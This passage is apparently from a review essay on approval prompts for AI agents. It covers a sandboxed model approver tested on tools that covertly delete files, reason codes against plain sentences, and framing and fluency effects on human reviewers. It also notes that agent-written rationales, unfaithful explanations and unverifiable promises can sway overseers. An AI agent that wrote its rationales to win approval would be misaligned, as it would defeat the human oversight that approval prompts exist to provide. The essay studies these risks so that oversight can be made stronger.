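2. It runs the command there with the network disabled, records what happens and withholds the output from the agent.
3. It reduces the recording to a short effects report, which covers lasting changes to files, attempted connections, output and any reading of protected files such as stored passwords.
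4. A model approver, meaning a language model that decides in place of a human reviewer, compares the report with the user's task.
5. If the model allows the command, Caper keeps the result. If not, it restores the snapshot and gives the agent a reason.

The report showed that a script called `check-deps.py`, whose name suggests it checks a project's software dependencies, had read a credentials file and tried to contact outside addresses. The model blocked the script. The report was 3.4 kilobytes, compared with 165 for the full recording. It also included the number of events it covered and the fact that the run had partly failed, so the model had some indication of what might be missing.

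Wu and colleagues tested this on 102 tasks in which a tool did what the user asked but also secretly deleted or overwrote another file. Each task had a harmless twin with the same request and command. They used the same model as the approver throughout and changed the information it received.

| Information given to the model approver | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Harmless twins blocked |
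|---|---|---|
| Conversation and command | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| The same, plus predicted effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| The same, plus observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |

A model predicted the effects by reading the command and the files it referred to, much as a separate model might do to write a plain-language explanation. These predictions reduced harm but did not help the approver allow the harmless twins. When the tool was a compiled program, which the predicting model could not read, the approver blocked every twin. With observed effects, the approver could distinguish the two groups, blocking the harmful command in 84.3% of the dangerous tasks and the corresponding command in 1.0% of the twins. Harm under predicted and observed effects differed by only four tasks, which is too small a difference to conclude that prediction is safer.

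A better report did not make up for a less capable approver. When Wu and colleagues gave a weaker model a report of observed effects, the share of harmless twins it blocked fell from 53.9% to 4.9%, but harm rose from 25.5% to 33.3%. The report seems to have made this model more likely to approve actions but no better at recognising damage.

On SABER, a separate benchmark of 682 tasks, 6.7% ended in harm with Caper, compared with 14.8% to 21.2% for six existing systems and 19.7% with no approval step. But the agent also safely completed fewer tasks with Caper, 48.6% compared with 57.4% with no approval step. Wu and colleagues had corrected errors in SABER's scoring, but Caper also had the lowest rate of harm under the original scoring, at 9.0%. Each system attempted each task only once.

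An effects report describes one run in one container, and the program may behave differently the next time it runs. Because the network is off, the report can show an attempted connection but not what would have followed. In the invented deletion example, it could list every file removed from the cache but would not show that other projects use those files, because those projects do not change during the run. The report is also a technical record written for a model, so a reviewer without technical training would need someone to turn it into a sentence.

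### What a model approver's answer can show

The source of the text also affects model approvers. Kodathala and colleagues found that models judged identical actions differently depending on whether the agent wrote the text or trusted software generated it from the recorded action. They state that this is not evidence about people, and the same caution applies to the results from Wu and colleagues. A model does not get tired of prompts or rush through them, and it can read a kilobyte of file changes in seconds.

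A model approver's stated reason for its verdict is harder to test, because nobody can check it by rerunning a written rule. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that models' explanations of their own decisions are questionable accounts of what caused those decisions. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) gives a medical example in which a patient's mental state had the largest effect on a Claude model's answers, but the model's explanations never mentioned it. However, *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that such explanations helped another model predict how the first would answer altered questions. A stated reason may therefore help predict how a model approver will behave, but it is weaker evidence than the record of a rule check.

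### Four ways a translation fails

Most of the failures in these tests involve sentences that are true as far as they go.

- The sentence omits arguments. A sample explanation in *Explanation-Bound Tool Execution* has the summary "Export the bounded requested collection." The structured fields beside it identify the collection, limit the export to 50 records and give the destination as a download by the user. A reviewer who saw only the summary would have none of these details.
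- One broad code covers different cases. In the same paper, `record_bound_mismatch` can mean that the call affects more records than the agent declared, that the declared number exceeds what the user permitted, or that the agent declared a limit where none applies. "The agent asked for too many records" fits the second case, may be false in the first and makes no sense in the third.
- The sentence leaves out a second reason, as in the housing case. Arunkumar recommends that explanations of eligibility decisions name every reason or at least mention that there is more than one.
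- The sentence is more certain than the evidence. If a code means that the server could not find the permitted destination, "This is going to the wrong place" turns a gap in the records into an accusation. Similarly, an effects report with no attempted connections does not justify "This command never uses the internet". Wu and colleagues instruct their model approver not to treat the absence of such an effect as proof of safety.

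### Codes fail too

A code can be as incomplete as a sentence, so this is not a reason for prompts to show codes alone. The housing applicants were given one reason when two applied, and a code such as `NET-ASSETS-OVER-LIMIT` would have sent them towards the same second denial. Lenders' notices can also leave out reasons. The official guidance on Regulation B states that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help an applicant, but Arunkumar points out that a notice that follows this advice can still leave the person without a remedy if more than four reasons apply independently.

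Codes preserve some distinctions that sentences tend to blur, such as the one between a wrong destination and a destination that the server could not confirm. But they leave out what the action will do. In the two projects with the same `make` command, a rule that requires approval before running build tools would produce the same correct code whether the command removed some old build files or destroyed the source.

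The results support working out the reasons and effects before choosing the words. When Arunkumar gave three small models a computed list of every reason, the average recourse validity of their explanations rose to 95%. A complete set of reason codes could serve as such a list.

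## Theory: how wording could inform or bias a reviewer

Even with a complete list of reason codes, designers still have to decide what the reviewer should read. A product can log a code for every pause and show it only to the administrator, so the disagreement between codes and sentences is mostly about the few lines on the approval card.

### The case for sentences

A reason code helps only reviewers who know what it means. A reviewer who has never seen `resource_id_mismatch` must look it up, ask a colleague or guess, and one in a hurry will probably guess. If the prompt gives the reason in a plain sentence, the reviewer doesn't have to do any of these.

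Plain language also lets the right person decide. For example, the accountant should decide whether an auditor receives raw invoices, because they know the client, but they may never have used a command line. If the prompt contains only a code, the accountant either approves the request without understanding it or hands the decision to a programmer who doesn't know the client.

A sentence can also explain consequences by including a fact about the particular case, such as that other projects use the cache, whereas a code covers only a condition that somebody foresaw when writing the rules. This is more useful when the agent asks about small steps, because a reviewer who sees a long job one command at a time can easily lose track of what the whole job is doing. According to Wang and colleagues, most of the 15 products with approval at run time ask about single commands or calls.

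### The case for codes

A reason code means the same thing every time, whereas a language model might describe one deletion as "clearing the cache" and a similar one as "removing shared files". A reviewer could reasonably take these for different kinds of request. Regular reviewers also learn to recognise codes without reading them closely, so they can pick out three unfamiliar ones in a queue of forty requests at a glance. This is much harder when each request is described in a sentence.

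Reason codes also let a security team count from the log how often each rule stopped the agent and how often reviewers then approved the request. If reviewers approve 99% of the requests under one code, the rule may be too broad, or the reviewers may have stopped checking. Either possibility is worth investigating, and the pattern would be hard to find by searching free text.

Reason codes also make testing and translation easier, because each code can have a fixed sentence. A company could check one sentence for each of the 49 codes in *Explanation-Bound Tool Execution* in ten languages, 490 sentences in all, before any customer saw them. It can't check in advance what a model will write about a new command. This is a reason to use codes inside the software, but it applies equally if the reviewer sees only the fixed sentences and not the codes.

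Finally, a code leaves little room for persuasion. It can't include "just", "safely" or "as you requested", which helps when hidden instructions in a document may have influenced the agent. This protection depends on trusted software choosing the code. It is also incomplete, because a code's name can itself sway the reviewer. For example, `high_risk_review` would worry most people more than `review_17`.

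### Showing both, and what it costs

A prompt that shows both a plain-language sentence and a reason code can serve an accountant as well as a programmer, and the code links the sentence to an exact entry in the log. Showing both can also expose a mistake. If the code is for a deletion outside the workspace but the sentence mentions only the build folder, an attentive reviewer has a reason to stop.

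The extra reading takes little time. At 240 words a minute, an ordinary silent reading speed, the 18-word sentence about the two folders takes four and a half seconds, and fifty such sentences take under four minutes. The bigger problem is probably attention, because a card with a command, a code and a sentence gives a reviewer more to skip. Someone who reads only one of the three may pick the least useful, and few reviewers are likely to compare them. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports from earlier studies that links to evidence can reduce people's reliance on wrong AI answers, although few people inspect the evidence.

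Reviewers can also be too reassured when a code and a sentence agree, since both will be wrong if they come from the same faulty record. A technical-looking code may make a sentence that the agent wrote itself seem more authoritative.

### Four ways that wording could change an answer

Better comprehension is the mechanism that advocates of plain language hope for. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, draw on older research by Laughlin and Adamopoulos into how one member of a group convinces the others of a correct answer. That research gives four conditions:

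- The group shares a vocabulary or a system of rules.
- There is enough information to reach the answer.
- Those who could not find the answer themselves know enough to recognise it.
- The person who has it is able and willing to demonstrate it, and has the time.

Replacing a code with a sentence helps reviewers who don't know what the code means, and mentioning that other projects use the cache gives them more information. But a reviewer who doesn't know what a cache is can find the sentence readable and still be unable to judge the request. If comprehension does improve, reviewers should refuse more unsafe proposals, approve more legitimate ones, or both.

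Framing, by contrast, changes how the facts are described but not the facts themselves. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman gave the classic demonstration in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981). They asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600. When the programmes were described by lives saved, one would certainly save 200 people and the other had a one-in-three chance of saving everyone. Most people chose the certain rescue. When the same programmes were described by deaths, 400 people would certainly die under the first, and the second had a one-in-three chance that nobody would die. Most people then chose the gamble.

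In this experiment, wording about losses made people take the risk rather than avoid it. An authorisation prompt is harder to classify because neither answer is clearly the safe one. Approving the deletion will certainly lose some files, while refusing it leaves a build that may or may not recover. A closer comparison comes from Irwin Levin and Gary Gaeth (1988), who found that people rated minced beef more favourably when it was described as "75% lean" than as "25% fat". Reviewers could likewise judge a deletion more favourably when the prompt says "frees 4 GB of disk space" than when it says "deletes 4 GB of files". If so, the favourable wording should raise approvals of both safe and unsafe proposals.

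A reason might win approval even if it is empty. Ellen Langer, Arthur Blank and Benzion Chanowitz (1978) sent experimenters to ask people at a photocopier whether they could go first. When the experimenters had only a few pages to copy, "because I have to make copies" worked about as well as a real reason, though everyone in the queue had to make copies. When they had more pages, it worked no better than giving no reason. The equivalent in a prompt would be "This command is needed to complete the task". If the parallel holds, such a line should work best on routine requests, which reviewers are also least likely to examine.

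Studies of people working with AI have had mixed results. Fok and Weld cite several in which adding an explanation raised trust in the AI's advice, and in one of them this happened regardless of the explanation's quality. The maze experiments discussed below found no such effect when the explanations were hard to follow.

Fluency is the most awkward mechanism for advocates of plain language, because editing a sentence to make it clearer may also make it more believable, even when it is false. Rolf Reber and Norbert Schwarz (1999) showed people short statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" in colours that were easy or hard to read against the background. People were more likely to judge the easy-to-read statements true. Smooth prose may have a similar effect. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* cites earlier work in which fluent, persuasive model text led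 people to accept wrong answers. A test that uses only accurate sentences would not detect this effect.

*Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) offers some indirect evidence on how training affects justifications. The study examined models' wrong answers that other language models, acting as raters, had accepted when shown the answer alone. For one small model's answers to school arithmetic problems, the raters caught 72% of these errors when they also saw the written justification. After that model was further trained on which responses people prefer, they caught 60%. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the training made the justifications for wrong answers more convincing. They also found that restyling a justification without adding information did not help the raters catch errors.

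However, longer explanations don't always make approval more likely. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, had five language models review restaurant recommendations. They kept the recommendation and the evidence the same and varied only the accompanying account of how an assistant had checked it. When the account was more elaborate, the models still caught nearly every error but rejected more of the correct recommendations. In the most susceptible model, the rate of these mistaken rejections rose from 58% to 96%. They happened partly because the models couldn't tell which restaurant a review described, and labelling the reviews made them much less frequent. People may react quite differently, but the experiment shows that designers can't assume they know whether a longer explanation will make approval more or less likely.

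### Explanations that make checking cheaper

Overreliance means accepting an AI's output when it is wrong. Many earlier studies found that explanations did not reduce it, and some researchers blamed human bias. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue instead that people weigh the effort of checking against what they expect to gain from it. On this view, an explanation reduces overreliance only if it makes checking take sufficiently less effort than working the answer out alone.

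A rough formula expresses the idea. Let *p* be the reviewer's estimate of the chance that a proposal is unsafe, *h* the loss it would cause and *k* the cost of checking. Checking is worthwhile when

p × h > k.

Suppose a reviewer thinks that one deletion in 50 is a mistake and that each mistake loses an hour of work. The expected loss per deletion is 72 seconds, so a 20-second check is worthwhile and a two-minute check is not. A sentence that gives the full paths might shorten the check from two minutes to 20 seconds. But if the same sentence also reassures the reviewer so much that they now expect only one mistake in 200, the expected loss falls to 18 seconds, and even the 20-second check no longer seems worthwhile.

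Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their argument in five studies with 731 people. Participants had to say which of four exits led out of a maze, with help from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. In some conditions the AI's path was highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, that path went through a wall, so anyone who followed it could see the error.

The highlighted path made no clear difference to overreliance on small and medium mazes, but reduced it on large ones, where finding the exit unaided was hard. Raising the bonus for a correct answer from one cent to 50 cents also reduced overreliance, which fits the claim that people respond to what is at stake. In a small exploratory study, the path turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 participants who saw this version accepted a wrong answer.

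When the AI gave its path through the maze in words ("left, up, right, up"), people relied on wrong answers about as much as when it gave no explanation. A long list of directions is hardly a plain-language explanation, though, since readers had to trace each word on the maze, much as they would have to decode a list of reason codes. The result counts against any format that makes readers work out what the words refer to, including a clear sentence about "the shared cache" that doesn't identify the folder.

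Fok and Weld go further and claim that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify the answer. They list 29 results from earlier studies. In the five where the explanation allowed verification, the person and the AI together did better than either alone. In 21 of the other 24, there was no such gain. In the remaining three, the AI's advice and confidence score produced the gain without any explanation. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld classified the explanations themselves, after the results had been published.

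They also point out that verification may work in only one direction. A legal path proves that a maze has an exit, but an illegal path doesn't prove that it has none. Similarly, a reviewer can check a prompt's claim "This deletes `../.cache`" by looking at the command, but would have to search everything else to check "This affects nothing else".

More controversially, Fok and Weld argue that for a single decision, an explanation's faithfulness to the AI's reasoning matters less than whether it helps the person verify the answer. This seems right about the agent's motives in an authorisation prompt, since a reviewer can judge a deletion without knowing what really led the agent to propose it. But faithfulness seems to matter when the prompt cites a rule, because a reviewer deciding whether to grant an exception needs to know which rule it is an exception to.

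Later work complicates the cost argument but doesn't refute it. Zhu and colleagues asked 19 undergraduates to judge answers to competition-level maths questions. The students judged 83.6% correctly from the answer alone and 80.9% with a written justification. They could check the answers themselves, so they had little need for the justification. A programmer who already understands `rm -rf` is in a similar position. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) suggests, but does not test, that explanations may reduce over-reliance if they give evidence without a recommendation. An authorisation prompt written this way would list the folders and leave out "safe to approve".

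### Sensitivity and response bias

A reviewer may approve more proposals because the wording makes them clearer or because it makes approving feel more comfortable. Signal detection theory separates these two effects. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies the theory to people who supervise AI, and the theory also suits authorisation prompts well.

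Signal detection theory assumes that each proposal gives the reviewer an impression of how safe it is. Legitimate proposals look safer on average than harmful ones, but the two groups overlap, since some harmless commands look alarming and some harmful ones look routine. The reviewer approves a proposal when the impression of safety passes a threshold. Sensitivity is the distance between the two groups' averages, and response bias is where the reviewer sets the threshold. For example, a sentry in wartime reacts to fainter noises and raises more false alarms because his threshold has changed, although his hearing is the same.

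Let *L* be the legitimate approval rate and *U* the unsafe approval rate. In the form that Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, use, sensitivity *d′* and response bias *c* are

d′ = z(L) − z(U)

c = −½ [z(L) + z(U)].

The function *z* converts a percentage into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(50%) is 0 and z(90%) is about 1.28. A sensitivity of zero means the reviewer approves unsafe proposals as often as legitimate ones. The reviewer leans towards approval when *c* is negative and towards refusal when it is positive.

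Wording can raise sensitivity only if it highlights a difference between the two groups. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) distinguishes between whether the relevant clue is available to the person overseeing a system and whether that person notices it. Better wording can help reviewers notice an available clue, but it can't help the reviewer of the disguised invoice file if the card doesn't record where the file's contents came from.

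### The same approval rate from good and bad wording

Suppose a reviewer approves 90% of legitimate proposals and 41% of unsafe ones. Sensitivity is 1.28 − (−0.22) = 1.5, and *c* is −0.53. Then suppose a designer makes the wording friendlier without adding information, which leaves sensitivity at 1.5 but moves *c* by 0.4 towards approval, to −0.93. Both *z* values rise by 0.4, to 1.68 and 0.18, so the reviewer now approves about 95% of legitimate proposals and 57% of unsafe ones.

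Another designer adds a fact that raises sensitivity to 2.0. If the reviewer still approves 90% of legitimate proposals, the *z* value for unsafe ones must be 1.28 − 2.0 = −0.72, and unsafe approvals fall to about 24%. The reviewer could instead use the new fact to approve more legitimate proposals and keep the unsafe approval rate the same. The last column of the table assumes that one proposal in ten is unsafe.

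| Wording | Sensitivity | Legitimate approved | Unsafe approved | All proposals approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.5 | 90% | 41% | 85% |
| Friendlier, no new information | 1.5 | 95% | 57% | 92% |
| More informative, legitimate approvals unchanged | 2.0 | 90% | 24% | 83% |
| More informative, unsafe approvals unchanged | 2.0 | 96% | 41% | 91% |

A higher approval rate alone can't show whether wording helped. A company that tracked only total approvals would see 92% with the friendlier wording and 91% with one of the informative results, and would have no reason to prefer either. It might reject the wording that cuts unsafe approvals to 24% because total approvals fall slightly.

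A shift in bias isn't always harmful. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) models people who take advice from an AI and finds that leaning towards acceptance improves results when the AI is more accurate than the person. In the example, the friendlier wording leads reviewers to approve about 2.4 more legitimate actions and 0.8 more unsafe ones in every 50 prompts. This is a net benefit if an unsafe approval does less than about three times the damage of a needless refusal. That might be true when the action affects a shared cache that refills itself, but not when it affects the only copy of the source code.

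### Bias and sensitivity in experiments with people

Benk and Miller asked 290 participants to judge whether a theme was present in a set of 16 words, some with help from an AI that was right 70% of the time. Designs in which the AI recommended an answer lowered participants' threshold for seeing a theme by 0.19 to 0.34, and adding an explanation to the recommendation produced the largest shift. Neither accuracy nor sensitivity differed significantly between the designs, so accuracy scores alone would not have revealed this bias. People who knew more about the task had higher sensitivity but were no less prone to the shift. The study varied the whole interface, so it doesn't show that changing the wording alone would have the same effect.

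Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, come closer to testing the text itself. They gave high-school graduates hard science and maths problems, each with an AI's answer, and asked whether the answer was correct. Half the answers were wrong. Each of five groups of 25 people saw a different kind of explanation or none. The first two columns of results in the table are the paper's figures, and the last two are calculated from them using the formulas above.

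| Shown with the answer | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Sensitivity | Response bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 0.16 | −0.18 |
| Argument that the answer is right | 74.0% | 58.0% | 0.44 | −0.42 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 0.54 | −0.19 |
| Summary of the model's reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 0.39 | −0.22 |
| The model's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 0.57 | −0.39 |

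According to the abstract, the model's reasoning and one-sided arguments persuade people to accept answers whether or not they are correct, and only the two-sided version helps people tell right from wrong. The figures only partly support this. One-sided arguments raised acceptance of wrong answers a little, but people who saw the full reasoning accepted no more wrong answers than those who saw nothing, and they were as accurate overall as the two-sided group. The two-sided version differed in that it improved accuracy while making people almost no more inclined to accept answers in general. Each group made about 100 judgements of correct answers and 100 of wrong ones, so differences of this size could easily be due to chance.

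## Experiments on phone permissions, security warnings and framing

The tasks in the maze, word-set and exam experiments had right answers, but nobody was giving permission for anything. Phone permissions are closer to the decision to authorise an AI agent. When an app requests access to the camera or the user's location, the user must allow or refuse it, and the developer can add a rationale such as "to scan your documents". Researchers can detect the effect of wording by changing that text while keeping the app and the permission the same. The permission experiments below compared only texts in ordinary English, so they can't show whether a sentence works better than a reason code.

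### One request in three framings

For *Analysing the Influence of Loss-Gain Framing on Data Disclosure Behaviour*, Bongard-Blanchy, Sterckx and colleagues (2023) asked 848 UK adults in November 2022 to imagine installing a fictional navigation app called Atlasly. Each person saw one request, for location, storage or the camera, in one of three wordings. The neutral version stated only that Atlasly would like access. The negative version added that declining "will deteriorate your user experience", and the positive version that accepting "will enhance your user experience". The table shows the share of people who accepted.

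| Permission | Negative | Neutral | Positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location | 94% | 96% | 91% |
| Storage | 57% | 43% | 31% |
| Camera | 42% | 37% | 32% |

The team had expected both additions to raise acceptance. Only the storage request showed a clear effect, with a gap of 26 percentage points between the negative and positive wordings, and acceptance was lower with the positive wording than with no addition. Neither wording differed reliably from the neutral one after the team corrected for multiple comparisons. The camera results fall in the same order, but differences that small could be chance. Almost everyone let a navigation app have their location, so the wording could make little difference there.

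The paper reports an effect size of *w* = 0.184 for the storage effect, between the conventional values for small (0.1) and medium (0.3). Calculating it from the paper's counts gives 0.22, which is also in that range.

The paper also reports that positive wording lowered acceptance across all three permissions together, from 62% to 52%. That comparison is less reliable because, by chance, more people in the neutral group saw the location request, which nearly everyone accepted. Weighting the permissions equally reduces the difference from 10 percentage points to about 7.

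The two wordings may also have differed in more than tone. Someone who reads that refusing will make the app worse may conclude that the app needs the permission, while "enhance" makes the permission sound like an optional extra. Participants may therefore have responded to what the sentences implied about the app. Distrust could also explain the result. Participants rated the storage request as less trustworthy with the positive wording than with the negative, and in the team's analysis this lower trust accounted for the lower acceptance. But they gave these ratings after answering the request, so some may have chosen a rating that fitted their answer.

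When participants explained their decisions, fewer than 1% mentioned the added messages, so asking them whether the wording had influenced them would probably have missed the effect.

Earlier studies of framing had mixed results. Bongard-Blanchy and colleagues cite two in which negative framing likewise increased disclosure of personal information and positive framing reduced it. They also cite studies of cookie banners and privacy notices that found no substantial effect. In two of those, the key phrases were inside long texts, and in one of these two, about two-thirds of participants said they hadn't read the text at all.

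### A reason compared with no reason

Adding a rationale is a larger change than rephrasing one, because it can give the user new information. *Understanding User Consent Choices* (Elbitar, 2025), a doctoral dissertation at Saarland University, includes an experiment on this that Elbitar and colleagues first published in 2021. They recruited 473 people in the United States through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Each participant used interactive mock-ups of four apps from a set of 30, with a goal for each, such as backing up a vehicle's data. The app requested permission either when it opened or when it needed the permission, with or without a rationale. Every rationale consisted of "This app requires access to your" followed by the permission and its purposes.

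When a request came as the app opened and had no rationale, people granted it 74% of the time. Asking at the point of need instead raised this to about 81%, adding a rationale alone raised it to about 89%, and doing both raised it to 92%. The 81% and 89% figures are calculated from the odds ratios that Elbitar reports, 1.48 for timing and 2.73 for the rationale. Odds are approvals divided by refusals, so a 74% approval rate means odds of nearly 3 to 1. Elbitar says the rationale made approval "173% more likely", but this is the increase in the odds, and the share of requests granted rose by only about 15 percentage points.

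Rationales also made people feel better informed. On a seven-point scale, the gain was 0.66 of a point when the request came as the app opened and 0.29 when it came at the point of need, where the purpose was already partly clear from the situation. Yet people correctly recalled all or part of the rationale in only 49% of their answers. Elbitar repeated the analysis with only the participants who had recalled at least one rationale, and the effect on approvals held, so careless readers can't fully explain it.

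When asked who had written the rationale, 57% of participants correctly named the app's developer and 37% named the phone's operating system. This suggests that users could also mistake an agent's own explanation for the system's if it appears inside a trusted approval card. Elbitar recommends introducing the rationale with the app's name and "says", so that users know who is making the claim.

An older experiment on iPhones found a smaller effect. *The effect of developer-specified explanations for permission requests on smartphone user behavior* (Tan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2014) reports on what Apple calls purpose strings, the short explanations that developers can add to a permission request. According to Xu's course presentation of the paper, which has the same title, the 568 participants approved 74% of requests that had a purpose string and 66% of those that didn't, a statistically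 significant difference.

*When Android Apps Request Location with a Reason*, a larger Google experiment, randomly assigned 2,579 Android users in the United States to location requests that differed in the type of app, whether they gave a reason, and what the reason said. The reasons made no detectable difference, even when they mentioned making money from the data. The type of app and users' characteristics did matter. For example, older people were more likely to give apps their precise location.

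Many of the 323 Android developers who answered the study's survey expected that giving reasons would increase approvals. Some also worried that apps would give dishonest reasons.

In the Google experiment, reasons had no detectable effect for the taxi app, which has an obvious need for location, or for the wallpaper app, which does not. The lack of effect is therefore probably not just due to people already knowing why an app needs their location. Elbitar's apps asked for six kinds of permission, some for functions that users could not see, and perhaps rationales help more with those. The disagreement is a good reason not to treat the 15-point increase as typical.

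Real phone use seems to fit Elbitar's result better. Cao (2020) followed 1,780 people in ten countries for 30 days through an app on their own phones. They refused requests with an explanation about half as often as requests without one, and they were more than twice as likely to refuse a request they had not expected. But this evidence is weaker in another way, because developers decided which requests to explain. Developers who gave explanations may also have made more sensible requests, and statistical controls can remove only some of that difference.

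### Which words matter once there is a reason

Elbitar's second experiment, published in 2025, gave every participant a rationale and varied its wording. To find out what developers write, Elbitar and colleagues first examined 9,489 popular Android apps and found 35,737 distinct sentences that appeared to be rationales. They classified 720 of these by hand. 58% named a specific function, 12% were vague, such as a statement that the app needed the permission to work, and 30% gave no function.

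The team then broke the sentences into parts and recombined them into 320 versions, 80 for each of four permissions. In an online experiment, 960 people from 31 countries each answered four randomly chosen requests. The simplest version was "Without storage permission, the app cannot work correctly", with the name of the permission changed as needed. About 64% of people would approve it, according to Elbitar's statistical model. The table shows how some changes to the wording affected approvals. The third column applies each odds ratio to that 64%, and the last gives the change in how informed people felt, in points on a seven-point scale.

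| Change to the text | Odds ratio for approval | Approval rate | Feeling informed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promises that no personal data leaves the phone | 1.43 | 72% | +0.24 |
| Mentions that the user can change the permission later | 1.28 | 69% | No clear change |
| Names a specific function | 1.12 (not significant) | 66% | +0.16 |
| Mentions a privacy policy on the developer's website | 1.07 (not significant) | 65% | +0.11 |
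| Describes what permission enables, not what refusal prevents | 1.03 (not significant) | 64% | No clear change |
| Uses "We would like access" | 0.71 | 56% | No clear change |

The most effective addition was a promise that participants could not check. Elbitar notes that a dishonest developer could exploit this and recommends that app stores verify such claims. Naming the function, as a good plain-language explanation should, made participants feel better informed and slightly more satisfied, but did not clearly change what they approved. Elbitar cautions that the experiment may have been too small to detect a minor effect.

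The experiment compared specific purposes with vague ones and found no significant difference in approvals. Popular accounts can easily confuse this with a comparison between giving a purpose and giving none. In *The power of words*, an article for the German research centre CISPA, Theobald (2025) tells developers to expect more approvals from "Please allow access to your storage to attach photos to your posts" than from "The app needs storage access". That may be true, since only the first gives a purpose.

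The polite wording reduced approvals. Elbitar suspects that "We would like" makes a permission sound optional, which would also explain why the promise of an "enhanced" experience did badly in the Luxembourg experiment. However, Elbitar found almost no difference in approvals between describing what permission enables and describing what refusal prevents. The two experiments described the loss differently. Elbitar's "Without this permission, you cannot scan your documents" is specific, while the "deteriorated" experience in the Luxembourg prompt is vague. Elbitar's figure is also an average over four permissions, and the Luxembourg effect was clear for only one of three. I would not give a product team a general rule about positive and negative wording based on this evidence.

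Tan and colleagues also tested whether the content of an explanation mattered. They invented an app called Party Planner and wrote 14 purpose strings for it. According to Xu, participants rated some strings more highly than others, but their approvals did not differ significantly. Elbitar goes a little too far in citing the paper as showing that any explanation raises approvals, whether or not it is meaningful. If the 568 participants were spread evenly over the 14 strings, about 40 people saw each one, and with groups that small even a 15-point difference between two strings could easily be missed. It is safer to conclude that having an explanation made a measurable difference and that any effect of its content was too small to measure in this study.

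All of these effects are small compared with the differences between people and between requests. In Elbitar's second experiment, the wording and participants' privacy attitudes together accounted for only 5% of the variation in approvals. In the Luxembourg experiment, changing the permission from storage to location raised acceptance by 53 points under the neutral wording, twice the largest effect of changing the wording.

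### What warnings add: understanding and the design of the buttons

Unlike a warning, a rationale usually gives the reader reasons to approve. *Studying the Effectiveness of Android Application Permissions Requests*, by Benton, Camp and Garg, reports two Mechanical Turk studies of the permission lists that Android apps displayed. It found the lists ineffective even with an added text warning, while an app's download count strongly affected whether participants installed it. Someone reviewing an agent's actions might likewise rely on the agent's good reputation and pay little attention to the text of the prompt.

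Browser warnings are the best-known case in which people's behaviour did not match their understanding. When Google's Chrome browser cannot verify that a connection is secure, it shows a plain sentence, "Your connection is not private", and a code such as `NET::ERR_CERT_DATE_INVALID`, which means the site's security certificate is out of date or not yet valid. In *Improving SSL Warnings*, Felt, Ainslie and colleagues (2015) redesigned this warning using published advice on writing warnings. They used short surveys to test whether people understood the new version and measured behaviour in a field experiment with Chrome users.

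Users still did not understand the warning well with the new text, but nearly 30% more users in total chose to stay safe. Felt and colleagues credit the visual design, which made the safe choice the prominent button and the option to continue to the site harder to find. Users could press the prominent button without understanding certificates.

Button design can also favour approval. In Elbitar's collection of 428 screenshots from Android apps, 19% made the button for granting permission more prominent than the button for refusing. Experiments on the wording of authorisation prompts therefore have to keep the buttons the same, or researchers may mistake the effect of a button's colour for an effect of the wording. A company that rewrites its prompts and redesigns its buttons in the same release will not know which change altered the approval rate.

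### Does reading more reduce framing?

If framing works mainly on people who know little about a choice, giving them more to read should weaken its effect. *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (Chandramouli and Gernand, November 2026) includes a small comparison with people. In late October, 198 students at Penn State each chose between a safe option and a gamble in four invented emergencies. The text described what would be saved in two of the emergencies and what would be lost in the other two. Before choosing, students could open as many as four of seven information cards on matters such as cost, timing and the worst case.

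| Cards opened | Chose the safe option, gain wording | Chose the safe option, loss wording | Gap in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 69% | 49% | 19 (8 to 30) |
| 2 or 3 | 66% | 70% | −4 (−18 to 12) |
| 4 | 67% | 61% | 6 (−6 to 17) |

The design can't establish that reading removed the framing effect, although the table seems to show this. The students chose how many cards to open, and those who read more may have been more careful to begin with. The wording also changed along with the topic and the order, since every student saw a disease outbreak and a reserve fund in gain wording first, then a storm and a wildfire in loss wording. Many had stopped reading by then, and students opened one card or none in 54% of the loss-worded decisions, compared with 28% of the gain-worded ones. Even the 19-point gap could partly reflect tiredness, or different feelings about people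 and forests.

The estimates in the lower rows are also too imprecise to show that the gap disappeared, since the interval for students who opened all four cards includes a gap of 17 points. When Chandramouli and Gernand tested whether the effect of framing differed between light and heavier readers, one statistical method gave a significant result (*p* = 0.03) and another did not (*p* = 0.06).

The paper's main experiment, on six language models, was better controlled because the researchers set the card limit themselves and presented each topic in both wordings. Without cards, the gaps ranged from 27 to 79 points. With a limit of four cards, the gap fell from 62 points to 4 for GPT-4.1 but rose from 60 to 66 for GPT-4o-mini. Most details on the cards also counted against the gamble, so the cards may have narrowed the gap by pushing models towards the safe option rather than by making them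 less sensitive to wording. All six models answered without reasoning first, and the paper cites other research in which reasoning models were largely insensitive to this kind of framing. Because the effect of the cards varied between models, it makes sense to test the particular model a product uses as an approver with more than one wording.

### Better judgement or more approvals?

None of the permission experiments used a set of requests with known right answers, so sensitivity can't be calculated for any of them. Negative wording raised acceptance of Atlasly's storage request, which might have helped people save maps for a journey or led them to expose their photographs. Neither the participants nor the researchers could know which, because the app did not exist.

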